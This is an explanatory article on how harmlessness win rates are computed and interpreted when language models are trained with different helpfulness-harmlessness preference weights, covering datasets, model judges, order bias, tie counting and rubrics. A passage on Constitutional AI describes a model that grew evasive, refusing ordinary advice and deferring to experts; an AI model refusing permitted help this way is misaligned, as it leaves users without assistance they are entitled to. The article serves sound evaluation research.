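# Harmlessness win rates across preference weights: how they are computed and what they show about safety

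## What is a harmlessness win rate, and what is a preference weight?

A harmlessness win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, told to put harmlessness first, prefers one language model's answer to another's. Researchers use it to test training methods that aim to make a model both helpful and harmless. Helpfulness is how well an answer serves the user's request, and harmlessness is how far it avoids causing or assisting harm. A preference weight sets how much the training emphasizes each. For example, a table in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the RACO version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness, a harmlessness win rate of 63.86% against DPO LW.

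Qwen3-4B-Instruct is a small language model, with about four billion parameters, that the Chinese company Alibaba has trained to follow instructions. RACO (Reward-free Alignment for Conflicted Objectives) is the method Chen and colleagues propose for training it further, and the "RACO version" is the resulting model. DPO LW (direct preference optimisation with loss weighting) is an older, simpler method for the same job. The opponent is the same Qwen model trained with DPO LW instead of RACO.

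The preference weight, w_help, is the share of the training objective that goes to helpfulness. Harmlessness gets 1 minus w_help, so a weight of 0.2 means one part helpfulness to four parts harmlessness. Both models in this comparison were trained with that weight. The win rate is the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model acting as judge, preferred the RACO model's answer. Here it was a little under two thirds, though the exact figure depends on how ties were counted. Two equally good models would each score about 50%.

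### Two labels on every pair

This kind of training starts from an SFT (supervised fine-tuning) model, which is a raw language model that a developer has trained on example answers until it replies to questions instead of just continuing text. The next stage needs preference pairs, each made up of one prompt, two answers and a label for the answer that somebody preferred. If there are two objectives, each pair needs two labels.

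*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a large dataset of this kind. It uses provocative questions written by red-teamers, people who try to draw bad behaviour out of a model. A small model, Alpaca-7B, answered each question several times, and more than 70 crowdworkers labelled the results. They first marked each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe, where safe meant no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and animal abuse. They then ranked the answers to each question once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, always placing safe answers above unsafe ones in the harmlessness ranking. The larger of the dataset's two releases has 333,963 safety labels and 361,903 comparisons on each criterion.

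The helpfulness ranking ignores harm. If a user asks how to make methamphetamine, a detailed and accurate recipe counts as both helpful and extremely harmful. This definition of helpfulness is narrower than the everyday one, so the same response in a pair can be labeled both more helpful and more harmful.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a second dataset from largely the same group at Peking University. It contains 265,000 question-answer pairs, labelled with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity, and 166,800 comparisons. Some comparisons have a separate label for each of the two objectives, while others have one overall label, for which the annotator weighed the objectives together. To test whether separate labels help, the group fine-tuned three Alpaca models on each kind of label and compared each fine-tuned model with the model it started from. On harmlessness,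 the models trained on separate labels won 86.5%, 94.0% and 92.5% of comparisons, against 86.1%, 88.6% and 86.8% for those trained on single labels. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the separate-label models were also trained with a different algorithm, which set an explicit limit on harm.

Agreement rates among annotators offer some independent support for this. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) found in *Safe RLHF* that crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall verdict. The RACO models learned from pairs in this family of datasets.

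### From pairs to a trained model

The older route from preference pairs to a better model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which goes through a scoring model. Dai and colleagues trained two of these: a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons, with a higher cost for a more harmful answer. Both rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength score and derives every win probability from the difference between scores. For two answers A and B with rewards R(A) and R(B),

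$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that either is preferred is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. The cost model also learns from the safe and unsafe labels, which set the border between the two at zero, so a positive cost means a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model towards answers with high reward and low cost.

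Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring models and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y^{+}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y^{-}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}|x)}\right)\right)\right].$$

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer the probability π_θ, the frozen SFT model gives it π_ref, and β is a positive constant that controls how closely the model in training stays to the SFT model. Each logarithm measures how much likelier an answer has become since training began, so the loss falls when the preferred answer becomes likelier relative to the rejected one. At the start both logarithms are zero and the loss on a pair is log 2, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability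 of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, the loss on that pair drops to 0.626.

Two sets of labels give two such losses. DPO LW adds w_help times the helpfulness loss to (1 − w_help) times the harmlessness loss. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used it as a comparison method. RACO uses the same two losses but changes the training step to deal with conflict between them.

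### Where the objectives collide, and where they do not

Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks. The other complies and is more detailed and better organised. An annotator who follows the guidelines prefers the compliant answer on helpfulness and the refusal on harmlessness. With DPO, the compliant answer is y⁺ in the helpfulness loss and y⁻ in the harmlessness loss. No training step can make it both more and less likely relative to the refusal, so the weight determines which way the model moves.

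The effect on actual answers can be milder than the example suggests. Chen and colleagues print two RACO models' replies to a request for a sexually explicit scene between two adults. The model with w_help at 0.2 refused in one sentence, and the model with w_help at 0.5 also refused but offered to write a romantic scene instead. Neither reply is dangerous, so a judge comparing them would be choosing between two styles of refusal.

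Many requests involve no conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The same two models replied to someone who had accidentally kicked the classmate in front and pretended nothing had happened. Both told the user to apologise, listen to the classmate's reaction, own up to it and be more careful, though the 0.2 model was a little more soothing and the 0.5 model a little more like a coach. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that extra weight on harmlessness does not reduce helpfulness on ordinary requests. One example that the researchers picked themselves is weak evidence, but it is plausible that the harmlessness loss has little effect when none of the likely answers is dangerous.

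Even when a message is hostile, a response can be both helpful and harmless. When a user announced a plan to break the brakes on an annoying person's bike, a RACO model with w_help at 0.8 told them not to, pointed out that it was illegal, and suggested a calm talk or speaking to an adult. That answer could rank first on both criteria. But the prompts in these datasets are mostly provocative by design, as are many in the tests, so harmlessness win rates are measured where the two criteria conflict most often. A user with everyday questions would see less difference between the models than the percentage implies.

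### Why several weights, and why comparisons

When the objectives conflict, people disagree about how much to favour each. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that one model fitted to average preferences will suit many users badly, and that developers should train a range of models and let each group choose. The weight is part of the training objective, so each new weight requires a new training run. They trained models at six weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The compute required had been an obstacle, but their method, MODPO, used 4.0 GPU-hours per model, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. The goal of such a sweep is to find a Pareto front, the set of models for which any gain on one objective means a loss on the other.

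Comparing methods across a sweep of weights is also fairer than comparing them at one weight, where a method may look safer only because it produces a model that refuses more. The sweep shows whether the method achieves more harmlessness at the same level of helpfulness. Chen and colleagues trained at five weights for their Pareto fronts and report win rates at three of them (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8).

Safe RLHF adjusts the weight during training instead of fixing it. It sets a limit on average cost, then raises the penalty for harm when the model is above the limit and lowers it when the model is below. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, and found that the extreme ones over-optimised one objective to the detriment of the other. The moderate ones did better, but not as well as the adjustable penalty. This is a fair argument for adjusting the penalty if a developer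 wants a single good model, but a weaker one if the developer wants users to state their own trade-off, which is the case that MODPO and RACO address.

A mathematical reason to prefer comparisons over scores is that the Bradley-Terry model predicts preferences only from differences in reward. Zhou and colleagues restate a consequence from the original DPO paper, that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every answer's reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. We therefore can't tell from a reward of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another which prompt the model handled better. Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels the unknown amount. The cost model partly avoids this problem because the safety labels fix its zero point, and Chen and colleagues plot reward and cost scores alongside their win rates.

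A win rate is built from comparisons between answers, which people find harder than judging whether a single answer is safe. Ji and colleagues report that the BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was more harmless. Many pairs presumably contain two safe answers or two unsafe ones, which differ only in degree.

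### From crowdworkers to model judges

Much of this practice comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2022 its researchers had crowdworkers compare answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and expressed the results as Elo scores, which come from chess and are based on the Bradley-Terry model. Anthropic also released comparison data on both qualities, along with the red-team questions that became the basis of BeaverTails. Dai and colleagues credit the use of Elo scores to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and others at Anthropic.

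Safe RLHF used the same method in 2023 but added GPT-4 as a judge alongside people. Both compared Alpaca-7B with the three models that Dai and colleagues had trained from it in succession. From Alpaca-7B to the last model, the harmlessness score rose by 237.98 points according to the people and by 268.31 according to GPT-4. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 268 points corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons. Helpfulness also rose, which is further evidence that the objectives do not always conflict. To compare their method with others, Dai and colleagues plotted win rates against the SFT model instead of Elo scores, with GPT-4 as the only judge.

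Zhou and colleagues did much the same for MODPO, also in 2023, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. They listed the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. Each group used a fixed baseline, meaning the same opponent at every weight.

By 2026, Chen and colleagues had replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.1 as the judge, while keeping the prompts and the rubric (the written instructions to the judge) from Safe RLHF. Their win-rate table compares each RACO model with a rival method's model trained at the same weight (a matched-weight baseline) instead of the SFT model, so the opponent is a different model in every row.

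How to interpret a win rate such as 63.86% depends on who judged the responses, which model was the opponent, and how many prompts were used. For the same pair of models in Safe RLHF, human judgments showed a helpfulness gain of 363.86 Elo points, while GPT-4's showed 244.91. The RACO model that scores 63.86% against DPO LW scores 78.92% against AMoPO, another method that trains on weighted preference pairs. A win rate of 60% could come from 10 prompts, where changing one verdict moves it by 10 percentage points, or from 1,000, where changing one verdict moves it by 0.1 points. Chen and colleagues' table gives percentages to two decimal places but doesn't give the number of prompts.

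## How is a win rate computed, from the prompts to the percentage?

To compute a win rate, researchers choose a set of prompts, have two models answer each one, ask a judge to compare the answers, and turn the verdicts into a percentage. Every step involves choices, and some can change the percentage by more than 20 points even when the models stay the same.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, compared Safe RLHF with their own method, HC-RLHF. Both methods train a model for helpfulness under a limit on harm, but HC-RLHF adds a margin for statistical uncertainty to the limit and rejects any model that fails a final safety test. They used each method to train one model from Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model. The HC-RLHF model won 34.94% of comparisons, tied 44.58% and lost 20.48%. Its win rate is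 therefore 34.9% if ties don't count as wins, 57.2% if each tie counts as half a win, and 63.0% if ties are excluded.

### Choosing the prompts

How often the two models can differ depends on the prompts. Dai and colleagues built the test set for Safe RLHF from three sources: prompts written for each of 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming. The red-teaming prompts may make the test harder for their own models than for others, because the red-teamers looked for requests that those models handled badly.

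The public code for Safe RLHF includes prompts in eight categories, such as crime, insults, privacy and physical harm. Chittepu and colleagues used these prompts for the comparison above. There were probably 83 of them, since that is the smallest number that gives exactly the published percentages, with 29 wins, 37 ties and 17 losses.

They also compared the same two models on 100 unseen test prompts drawn at random. HC-RLHF won 49, tied 18 and lost 33, so ties were less than half as common as on the 83 prompts. One would expect many ties on a test set with many prompts that both models refuse in much the same way, but the prompts may not be the only reason for the difference. The judge was also told to rate harmlessness alone on the 100 prompts, and overall quality with priority to harmlessness on the 83.

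### Generating the answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores to probabilities and draws one. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how often it draws an unlikely token. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A lower temperature favours the likeliest tokens, and at a temperature of zero the model always takes the top one. Suppose the first token of the response to a dangerous request settles whether the model refuses or complies, and the model refuses 80% of the time at a temperature of 1. It would refuse 91% of the time at 0.6, 99% of the time at 0.3, and always at zero. A low temperature can therefore hide harmful answers that the model would sometimes give at a higher one. It can also hide the occasional refusals of a model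 that usually complies.

Chen and colleagues generated the RACO answers at a temperature of 0.6. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (Bao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used 0.3 for a similar harmlessness comparison. At either setting, a second run would produce different answers and change some of the verdicts, so one answer per prompt is only a sample of the model's behavior.

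Researchers also set a maximum length, 2,048 tokens for RACO and 1,024 for Bao and colleagues. If an answer reaches the limit, the judge sees only the part before the cut. This could matter for what Dai and colleagues call partial harmfulness, in which a model gives harmful information and then criticises it, or refuses a request but supplies the information anyway. Cutting the answer short could remove the criticism in the first case and the harmful information in the second. A limit of 2,048 tokens should rarely matter for a chat answer.

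### Asking the judge

The judge receives the prompt and both answers, with neutral labels such as "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2". In the HC-RLHF comparison, the judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer from 1 to 10. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores are a tie.

This conversion discards the margin, so 10 against 1 counts the same as 8 against 7. Whole-number scores also make ties likely. If both models politely refuse to help with a burglary, for example, both could easily get an 8. Bao and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose A, B or, if the answers were equally good, C, so a tie required the judge to decide that they were equal. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) describes a finer scale with five verdicts, from "A much better" to "B much better", which keeps some of the margin.

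Another choice is whether the judge gives its reasons before or after the scores. Chittepu and colleagues asked for the scores first, while Dai and colleagues asked for a comparison of the answers first. A model writes its output in order, so an explanation that follows the scores cannot influence them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for the reasons first so that the judge relies less on superficial cues such as an answer's position.

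A program must then extract the scores or the verdict from the judge's text, and this sometimes fails. Bao and colleagues also used Llama 2 chat models as judges, to label harmlessness data for training. With ordinary prompting, they could not extract a verdict from 22.5% of the smallest model's outputs, compared with 0.6% of the largest model's, and they discarded these cases. Such failures should be rare with a strong judge, but discarding them can bias the win rate if they cluster on certain prompts. Bao and colleagues suggest that a judge may not follow the required format when it judges both answers unacceptable, and a safety test should count those cases.

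Even at a temperature of zero, a model judge can change its verdict when it sees the same comparison again. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 model judges on 2,303 pairs of answers to safety prompts. When they reran the comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, the most of any judge. The changes largely cancelled out, and no win rate moved by more than 0.6 points. On a test of 83 prompts, 5.7% would be about five verdicts, and so few changes are less likely to cancel out.

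### Order effects

The order of the answers matters much more. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant swapped the two answers in every pair, a model's win rate shifted by 29 points with Claude 3 Haiku as judge and by 23 points with GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the HC-RLHF comparison. The shift was 15 points for GPT-4o, 4 for GPT-4 Turbo, and close to zero for two judges. Most judges favoured the second answer, but Llama 3 70B favoured the first by 18 points.

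Those judges are fairly old, but some newer ones have the same problem. In *BayesJudge* (2026), models compared summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave verdicts that depended on the order in 908 cases. In 794 of them it chose the second summary both times, and in only one did it choose the first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases and leaned much less towards the second position. Small models can be very unreliable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that swapping the answers failed to reverse the verdict on 76.2% of pairs for Llama 3 8B and 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model that RACO starts from.

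The direction of a judge's order bias can change with the task, so measuring it once and subtracting it from later results may not be valid. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second answer on safety prompts and on summaries, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. It is safer to correct for order within each evaluation by having the judge compare every pair twice, once in each order.

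*The Format is the Filter* shows why this works. Turn the five verdicts into numbers, from +2 if the answer in slot A is much better to −2 if the answer in slot B is. Let q be the judge's real preference for the model under test and b its preference for slot A. The model's answer goes in slot A the first time and in slot B the second time, so q changes sign and b does not:

$$v_1 = q + b, \qquad v_2 = -q + b, \qquad q = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}.$$

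For a DeepSeek judge, q averaged −0.52 and b averaged −0.33, so the judge preferred the reference answer but also leaned towards slot B. The reference answer's measured lead would have been 0.85 with that answer in slot B and only 0.19 with it in slot A. Averaging the two orders gives 0.52. The calculation assumes that the slot adds the same amount to every verdict, and that the step from a tie to "slightly better" is as large as the step from "slightly better" to "much better". Neither assumption is exactly true, especially at the ends of the scale.

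If the judge only names a winner, a common rule is to accept its verdict when it picks the same answer in both orders and to record a tie otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends this rule. Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 100 prompts. It prefers X on 46 prompts and Y on 31, whatever the order, and on the other 23 it picks whichever answer comes second. X wins 69% of the time if its answers always come second, and 46% if they always come first. Judging in both orders gives X 46 wins, 31 losses and 23 ties, or a win rate of 57.5% if each tie counts as half a win.

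Another rule, possible when answers are scored, is to average each answer's two scores and compare the averages. This can give a different result. If X beats Y by 9 to 7 in one order and loses by 7 to 8 in the other, the first rule records a tie because the verdicts conflict. The second rule records a win for X, whose average is 8 to Y's 7.5.

Chittepu and colleagues told the judge not to let the order affect its scores, and also randomised the order. Randomising costs half as much as judging every pair twice, and in the example of X and Y it would also give 57.5% on average. But chance would then decide the 23 order-dependent prompts, typically moving the result by two or three points in either direction. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) explores another way to save money, which is to predict from a judge's internal activations, during a single comparison, whether its verdict would change if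 the answers were swapped. None of these methods removes a bias that depends on the answer itself rather than its position, such as a preference for answers that begin with an apology.

### Counting the ties

Suppose that a model has W wins, T ties and L losses. There are three common ways to turn them into a win rate:

$$\text{wins only} = \frac{W}{W+T+L}, \qquad \text{ties as half} = \frac{W + T/2}{W+T+L}, \qquad \text{ties dropped} = \frac{W}{W+L}.$$

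For HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF, these are 29/83, 47.5/83 and 29/46. The table applies the same formulas to three other comparisons that Chittepu and colleagues made with models trained from Qwen2.5-3B.

| Comparison | Wins, ties, losses | Wins only | Ties as half | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF, 83 category prompts | 29, 37, 17 | 34.9% | 57.2% | 63.0% |
| HC-RLHF against Safe RLHF, 100 test prompts | 49, 18, 33 | 49.0% | 58.0% | 59.8% |
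| HC-RLHF against the SFT model, 83 category prompts | 66, 12, 5 | 79.5% | 86.7% | 93.0% |
| Safe RLHF against the SFT model, 83 category prompts | 45, 29, 9 | 54.2% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

HC-RLHF won more often than it lost, even though its win rate was only 34.9%. When the rate counts only wins, the break-even point depends on the number of ties. If 44.58% of comparisons are ties, two equally good models each win 27.7%, so 34.9% is above the break-even point. Under the other two conventions, equally good models always score 50%.

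The way ties are counted can also change which of two results looks better. When only wins count, HC-RLHF did far better against Safe RLHF on the 100 test prompts than on the 83 category prompts. When ties are dropped, it did slightly worse on the test prompts. The size of a gap changes too. Measured against the SFT model, HC-RLHF is ahead of Safe RLHF by 25 points when only wins count, 15 when a tie counts as half a win, and about 10 when ties are dropped.

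Dropping ties always gives a result at least as far from 50% as counting them as half. If t is the share of ties, then

$$\text{ties as half} - 50\% = (1-t)\,(\text{ties dropped} - 50\%).$$

In the HC-RLHF example, counting ties as half instead of dropping them shrinks the lead over an even score from 13.0 points to 7.2. Dropping ties shows how often a model wins when the judge picks a winner, but the resulting 63.0% ignores 37 of 83 prompts, so it sounds more impressive than it should. Counting ties as half uses every prompt, but many easy prompts will push the result towards 50%. Counting ties as half is probably the best default for a single number. Publishing wins, ties and losses separately, as Chittepu and colleagues did in percentages, is better still, because readers can then apply whichever convention they prefer.

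Readers also need to know which counts are wins and which are losses. The caption of the HC-RLHF table first gives the order as lose, tie, win, but then describes each cell as showing how often the row's model "wins, ties, or loses". The first order must be right, because Chittepu and colleagues report that HC-RLHF did better than the SFT model, and under the second order it would have lost on 79.52% of the category prompts. With ties counted as half a win, HC-RLHF's win rate against Safe RLHF is 57.2%, but reading the counts in the wrong order would give 42.8%.

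The RACO table gives one percentage per comparison, with no counts, but the percentages suggest that the test used 83 prompts. Chen and colleagues reused prompts from Safe RLHF, which had 83, and all six win rates for Qwen3-4B-Instruct are within 0.01 points of a whole or half number out of 83. For example, the 63.86% win rate against DPO LW is 53 out of 83, and the 78.92% against AMoPO is 65.5 out of 83. This pattern would be very unlikely if the test had some unrelated number of prompts. The half suggests that ties count as half a win, though it could also come from judging each prompt in both orders and counting the two verdicts separately, so that a split verdict adds half a win. Under either method, the break-even point in the table is very likely 50%.

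### From win rates to Elo ratings and back

A win rate describes one pair of models. To put several models on one scale, researchers can fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the pairwise results. Each model i gets a strength s_i, and the predicted chance that model i beats model j is σ(s_i − s_j), the same formula that reward models use for answers. If w_ij is the number of times that i beat j, the fit chooses the strengths that make the observed results most likely, by maximising

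$$\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

The formula has no place for ties, so researchers have to convert them first, for example by giving each model half a win.

Elo ratings express the same strengths in different units. On the usual scale, the expected win rate of a model with a rating lead of D points is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad D = 400 \log_{10}\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

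One unit of Bradley-Terry strength equals about 174 Elo points (400/ln 10). Only differences between ratings matter, so the starting value is arbitrary. Dai and colleagues started their models at 1,200, then shifted the scale in their charts so that Alpaca-7B had 1,000.

Safe RLHF gained 268.31 points on harmlessness with GPT-4 as the judge. Dividing by 400 gives 0.671, and 10 to the power of −0.671 is 0.213, so the expected win rate is 1/(1 + 0.213), or 82.4%. The 237.98-point gain under human judges converts to 79.7%, which is within three percentage points of the GPT-4 result. The gap was larger on helpfulness, with win rates of 80.4% under GPT-4 and 89.0% under human judges.

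These percentages are predictions from the fit and may differ from the win rates in direct comparisons. Dai and colleagues compared four models, which makes six pairs, but four ratings have only three independent differences. The fit therefore cannot match all six win rates exactly unless they happen to be consistent with one another, and it can be misleading if, for example, model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

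The larger a model's Elo lead, the less each additional point raises its expected win rate. Gaining 100 points raises the rate from 50% to 64% for an evenly matched model, but only from 82% to 89% for a model already 268 points ahead. The Elo difference also depends on how ties are counted. The HC-RLHF model's verdicts against Safe RLHF translate into a lead of 51 points if ties count as half a win and 93 points if ties are dropped. Using the wins-only figure of 34.9% in the formula would instead place the model 108 points behind.

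## What does the judge reward when asked about harmlessness?

Every harmlessness rubric ranks a safe answer above a dangerous one, but rubrics differ in what they reward when both answers are safe, as they usually are with well-trained models. Dai and colleagues report that crowdworkers flagged only 2.45% of the answers from their final Safe RLHF model as harmful. If two models each had that rate, both answers would be safe in at least 95% of comparisons, and the win rate would depend almost entirely on how the judge chooses between safe answers.

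### Four rubrics

The Safe RLHF paper's rubric for GPT-4 lists the same 14 harm categories that the crowdworkers used. The judge checks, for example, that an answer is factual about ethics, law and safety, and that it avoids political controversy or handles it neutrally, so an inaccurate or opinionated answer can lose on harmlessness. An answer that passes in every category should score above 5 out of 10, and an unsafe one below 5. The judge should also reward following the user's instructions, and an answer that is already safe "has to try to bring more helpful information", so the rubric largely rewards helpfulness among safe answers.

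The public code for Safe RLHF contains a shorter rubric, which Chittepu and colleagues used for their 83 category prompts. The judge gives each answer one overall score for harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, giving priority to harmlessness. The rubric mentions discrimination, the law, pornography, insults and privacy, but not self-harm or misinformation. It has no fixed score that separates safe answers from unsafe ones, so the judge has to decide how much helpfulness can make up for a small risk.

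MODPO's harmlessness rubric is adapted from the one in the Safe RLHF code. The list of harms is nearly the same, but the judge must score harmlessness without considering helpfulness. The judge must also try to avoid giving both answers the same score, which reduces ties but pushes it to find a difference between two equally harmless answers.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic paper, used crowdworkers as judges. They talked to the models and chose the reply they preferred from two at each turn. For harmlessness, they were instructed to penalize evasiveness when both replies were harmless.

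### One request under all four

Suppose a user asks two models how to get into a former partner's email account, and both give safe replies. One says, "I can't help with that." The other also refuses, but explains that breaking into an account is illegal, suggests a lawyer if the user needs the emails as evidence, and offers to help secure the user's own accounts.

Under the 14-category rubric, both replies should score above 5, and the second should win because it is more helpful. It should also win under the combined rubric, which gives credit for helpfulness and detail, and under Anthropic's instructions, which penalise the first reply as evasive. Only the MODPO rubric gives no reason to prefer the second reply. A tie would be natural under that rubric, but the judge is told to avoid ties, so it may choose based on something incidental, such as tone.

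Suppose a third model gives the same useful advice but adds a hint about how people guess security questions. If the judge considers the hint harmful, this answer should lose to the bare refusal under three of the rubrics. It could win under the combined rubric if the judge thinks the useful advice outweighs a small risk. The table gives the verdict expected from each rubric's wording.

| Rubric | What counts | Bare refusal or refusal with alternatives? | Bare refusal or useful answer with a risky hint? |
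|---|---|---|---|
| 14-category (Safe RLHF paper) | Harmlessness, then helpfulness among safe answers | Refusal with alternatives | Bare refusal |
| Combined (Safe RLHF code) | Harmlessness, helpfulness and detail in one score | Refusal with alternatives | Either |
| Harmlessness-only (MODPO) | Harmlessness | Either | Bare refusal |
| Anti-evasion (Anthropic) | Harmlessness, with a penalty for evasiveness if both replies are safe | Refusal with alternatives | Bare refusal |

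The win rates in the RACO table use the combined rubric. The caption describes them as "focusing on harmlessness", but Chen and colleagues explain in the text that the judge gives an overall score that considers both helpfulness and harmlessness and prioritises harmlessness. A RACO model can therefore win because its refusal is more useful, or even because its answer is much more helpful, though slightly riskier. Chen and colleagues note that, when the training weight on harmlessness is high, RACO can score slightly lower than its rivals on harmlessness and much higher on helpfulness. Those RACO models would probably do worse under the harmlessness-only rubric.

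Helpfulness may also have affected the HC-RLHF results under the 14-category rubric. Chittepu and colleagues had the judge compare HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on both harmlessness and helpfulness, using the same 100 test prompts. Counting ties as half a win, HC-RLHF's win rate was 58.0% on harmlessness and 64.0% on helpfulness. For models trained from Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, the figures were 58.5% and 62.5%. Because HC-RLHF limits harm more strictly, one might have expected a larger lead on harmlessness. Perhaps most answers were already safe and the judge was largely rewarding helpfulness both times, or HC-RLHF may simply have improved both qualities.

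### When the ranking reverses

Kundu and colleagues show that measuring harmlessness differently can reverse a ranking. They trained three 175-billion-parameter models using Constitutional AI, which replaces human labels with a model's judgments based on written principles. One model learned from human labels on helpfulness and AI feedback on conventional harms. The other two learned from AI feedback based on a principle that amounts to "do what's best for humanity", and only one of them also used the human helpfulness labels.

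The model without helpfulness labels became more evasive during training. When asked about self-preservation, for instance, it declined to give advice and told the user to consult human experts. Crowdworkers penalised such replies, and the model's harmlessness Elo score fell late in training. Kundu and colleagues also rated each model's harmfulness from 0 to 4, using a scoring model trained on red-teamers' ratings of how successfully they had elicited harmful replies. On this scale, the evasive model was the least harmful of the three.

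Kundu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to evasiveness, which the crowdworkers penalized and the absolute score did not. The two tests also used different prompts and different kinds of judge, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the instructions, although one would expect them to produce this reversal. The evasive model would suit a developer who wants a model that never says anything dangerous, but not one who wants a safe assistant that people will use.

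### How well could any judge agree with people?

It is tempting to treat the 66.53% agreement on safety among Safe RLHF's crowdworkers in 2023 as a ceiling on how well a model judge can agree with people, but the real ceiling is probably higher. Suppose that one answer in each pair is really safer, and that each annotator independently picks it with probability p. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

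$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Two annotators agree 66.53% of the time, which gives a p of about 0.79, so a perfect judge would match a single annotator's choice about 79% of the time. The results for the cost models of Dai and colleagues are consistent with this. Over three rounds of training, the models ranked pairs of test answers in the same order as the human labels 74% to 76% of the time. The 79% estimate is rough, because annotators who follow the same guidelines will share some mistakes, and some pairs may have no right answer.

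Agreement rates also depend on how researchers measure them. Dai and colleagues checked at least 10% of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. That is far higher than the 67% agreement among crowdworkers, probably because approving someone else's label is easier than arriving at the same label independently. A study in which people review a judge's verdicts would likewise find more agreement than one in which they compare the answers without seeing the verdict.

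A judge can disagree with people on many individual pairs and still rank models correctly, as long as its errors are random. If it picks the better answer 79% of the time, whichever model wrote it, a model that is really better on 70% of prompts gets a measured win rate of

$$0.70 \times 0.79 + 0.30 \times 0.21 = 0.616.$$

The better model's lead shrinks from 20 points above an even score to about 12, but it stays ahead. This may be why GPT-4 and human judges gave similar harmlessness Elo gains in Safe RLHF. Errors that favour one model's style are a more serious problem, because adding prompts does not average them out.

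### Apologies, length and family ties

Apologies are the clearest example. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges and found that apologetic wording alone could skew a judge's preferences by up to 98%. Larger judges were not consistently more resistant, and combining several judges' verdicts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Harmlessness training often changes how a model phrases its refusals, so a new model could win simply because it apologizes more often. A researcher could check for this by removing the apologies from both models' answers and running the comparison again.

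Length is harder to separate from quality. The 14-category rubric includes an instruction to ignore length, but it also rewards helpful information, which a longer refusal has more room for. The combined rubric rewards detail outright. If a long refusal beats a short one under that rubric, the judge may be following its instructions, but it would be a mistake to describe the result as a gain in harmlessness.

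Judges may also favour their own answers or those of closely related models. This bias should matter little in the RACO table, because GPT-5.1 compares models that started from the same Qwen or Gemma model, so neither side is obviously closer to the judge. It would be a greater concern if GPT-5.1 compared an OpenAI model with one from another company.

A judge's own safety rules can also limit what it can rate. The MODPO paper used GPT-4 to judge harmlessness but the older GPT-3.5 to judge helpfulness, because rating how well an answer serves a dangerous request violated GPT-4's content policy. A difference between the paper's harmlessness and helpfulness win rates may therefore partly reflect the change of judge.

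Better prompting can reduce some errors. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on a dataset of toxic online comments with two prompts, separately and combined. The combination caught more of the toxic comments and raised fewer false alarms than either prompt alone. Today's judges are also much stronger than those of 2023 and should be better at spotting dangerous content. But even a stronger judge has no basis for ranking two safe refusals by harmlessness if the rubric doesn't define what makes one more harmless than the other.

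### Scoring models as judges

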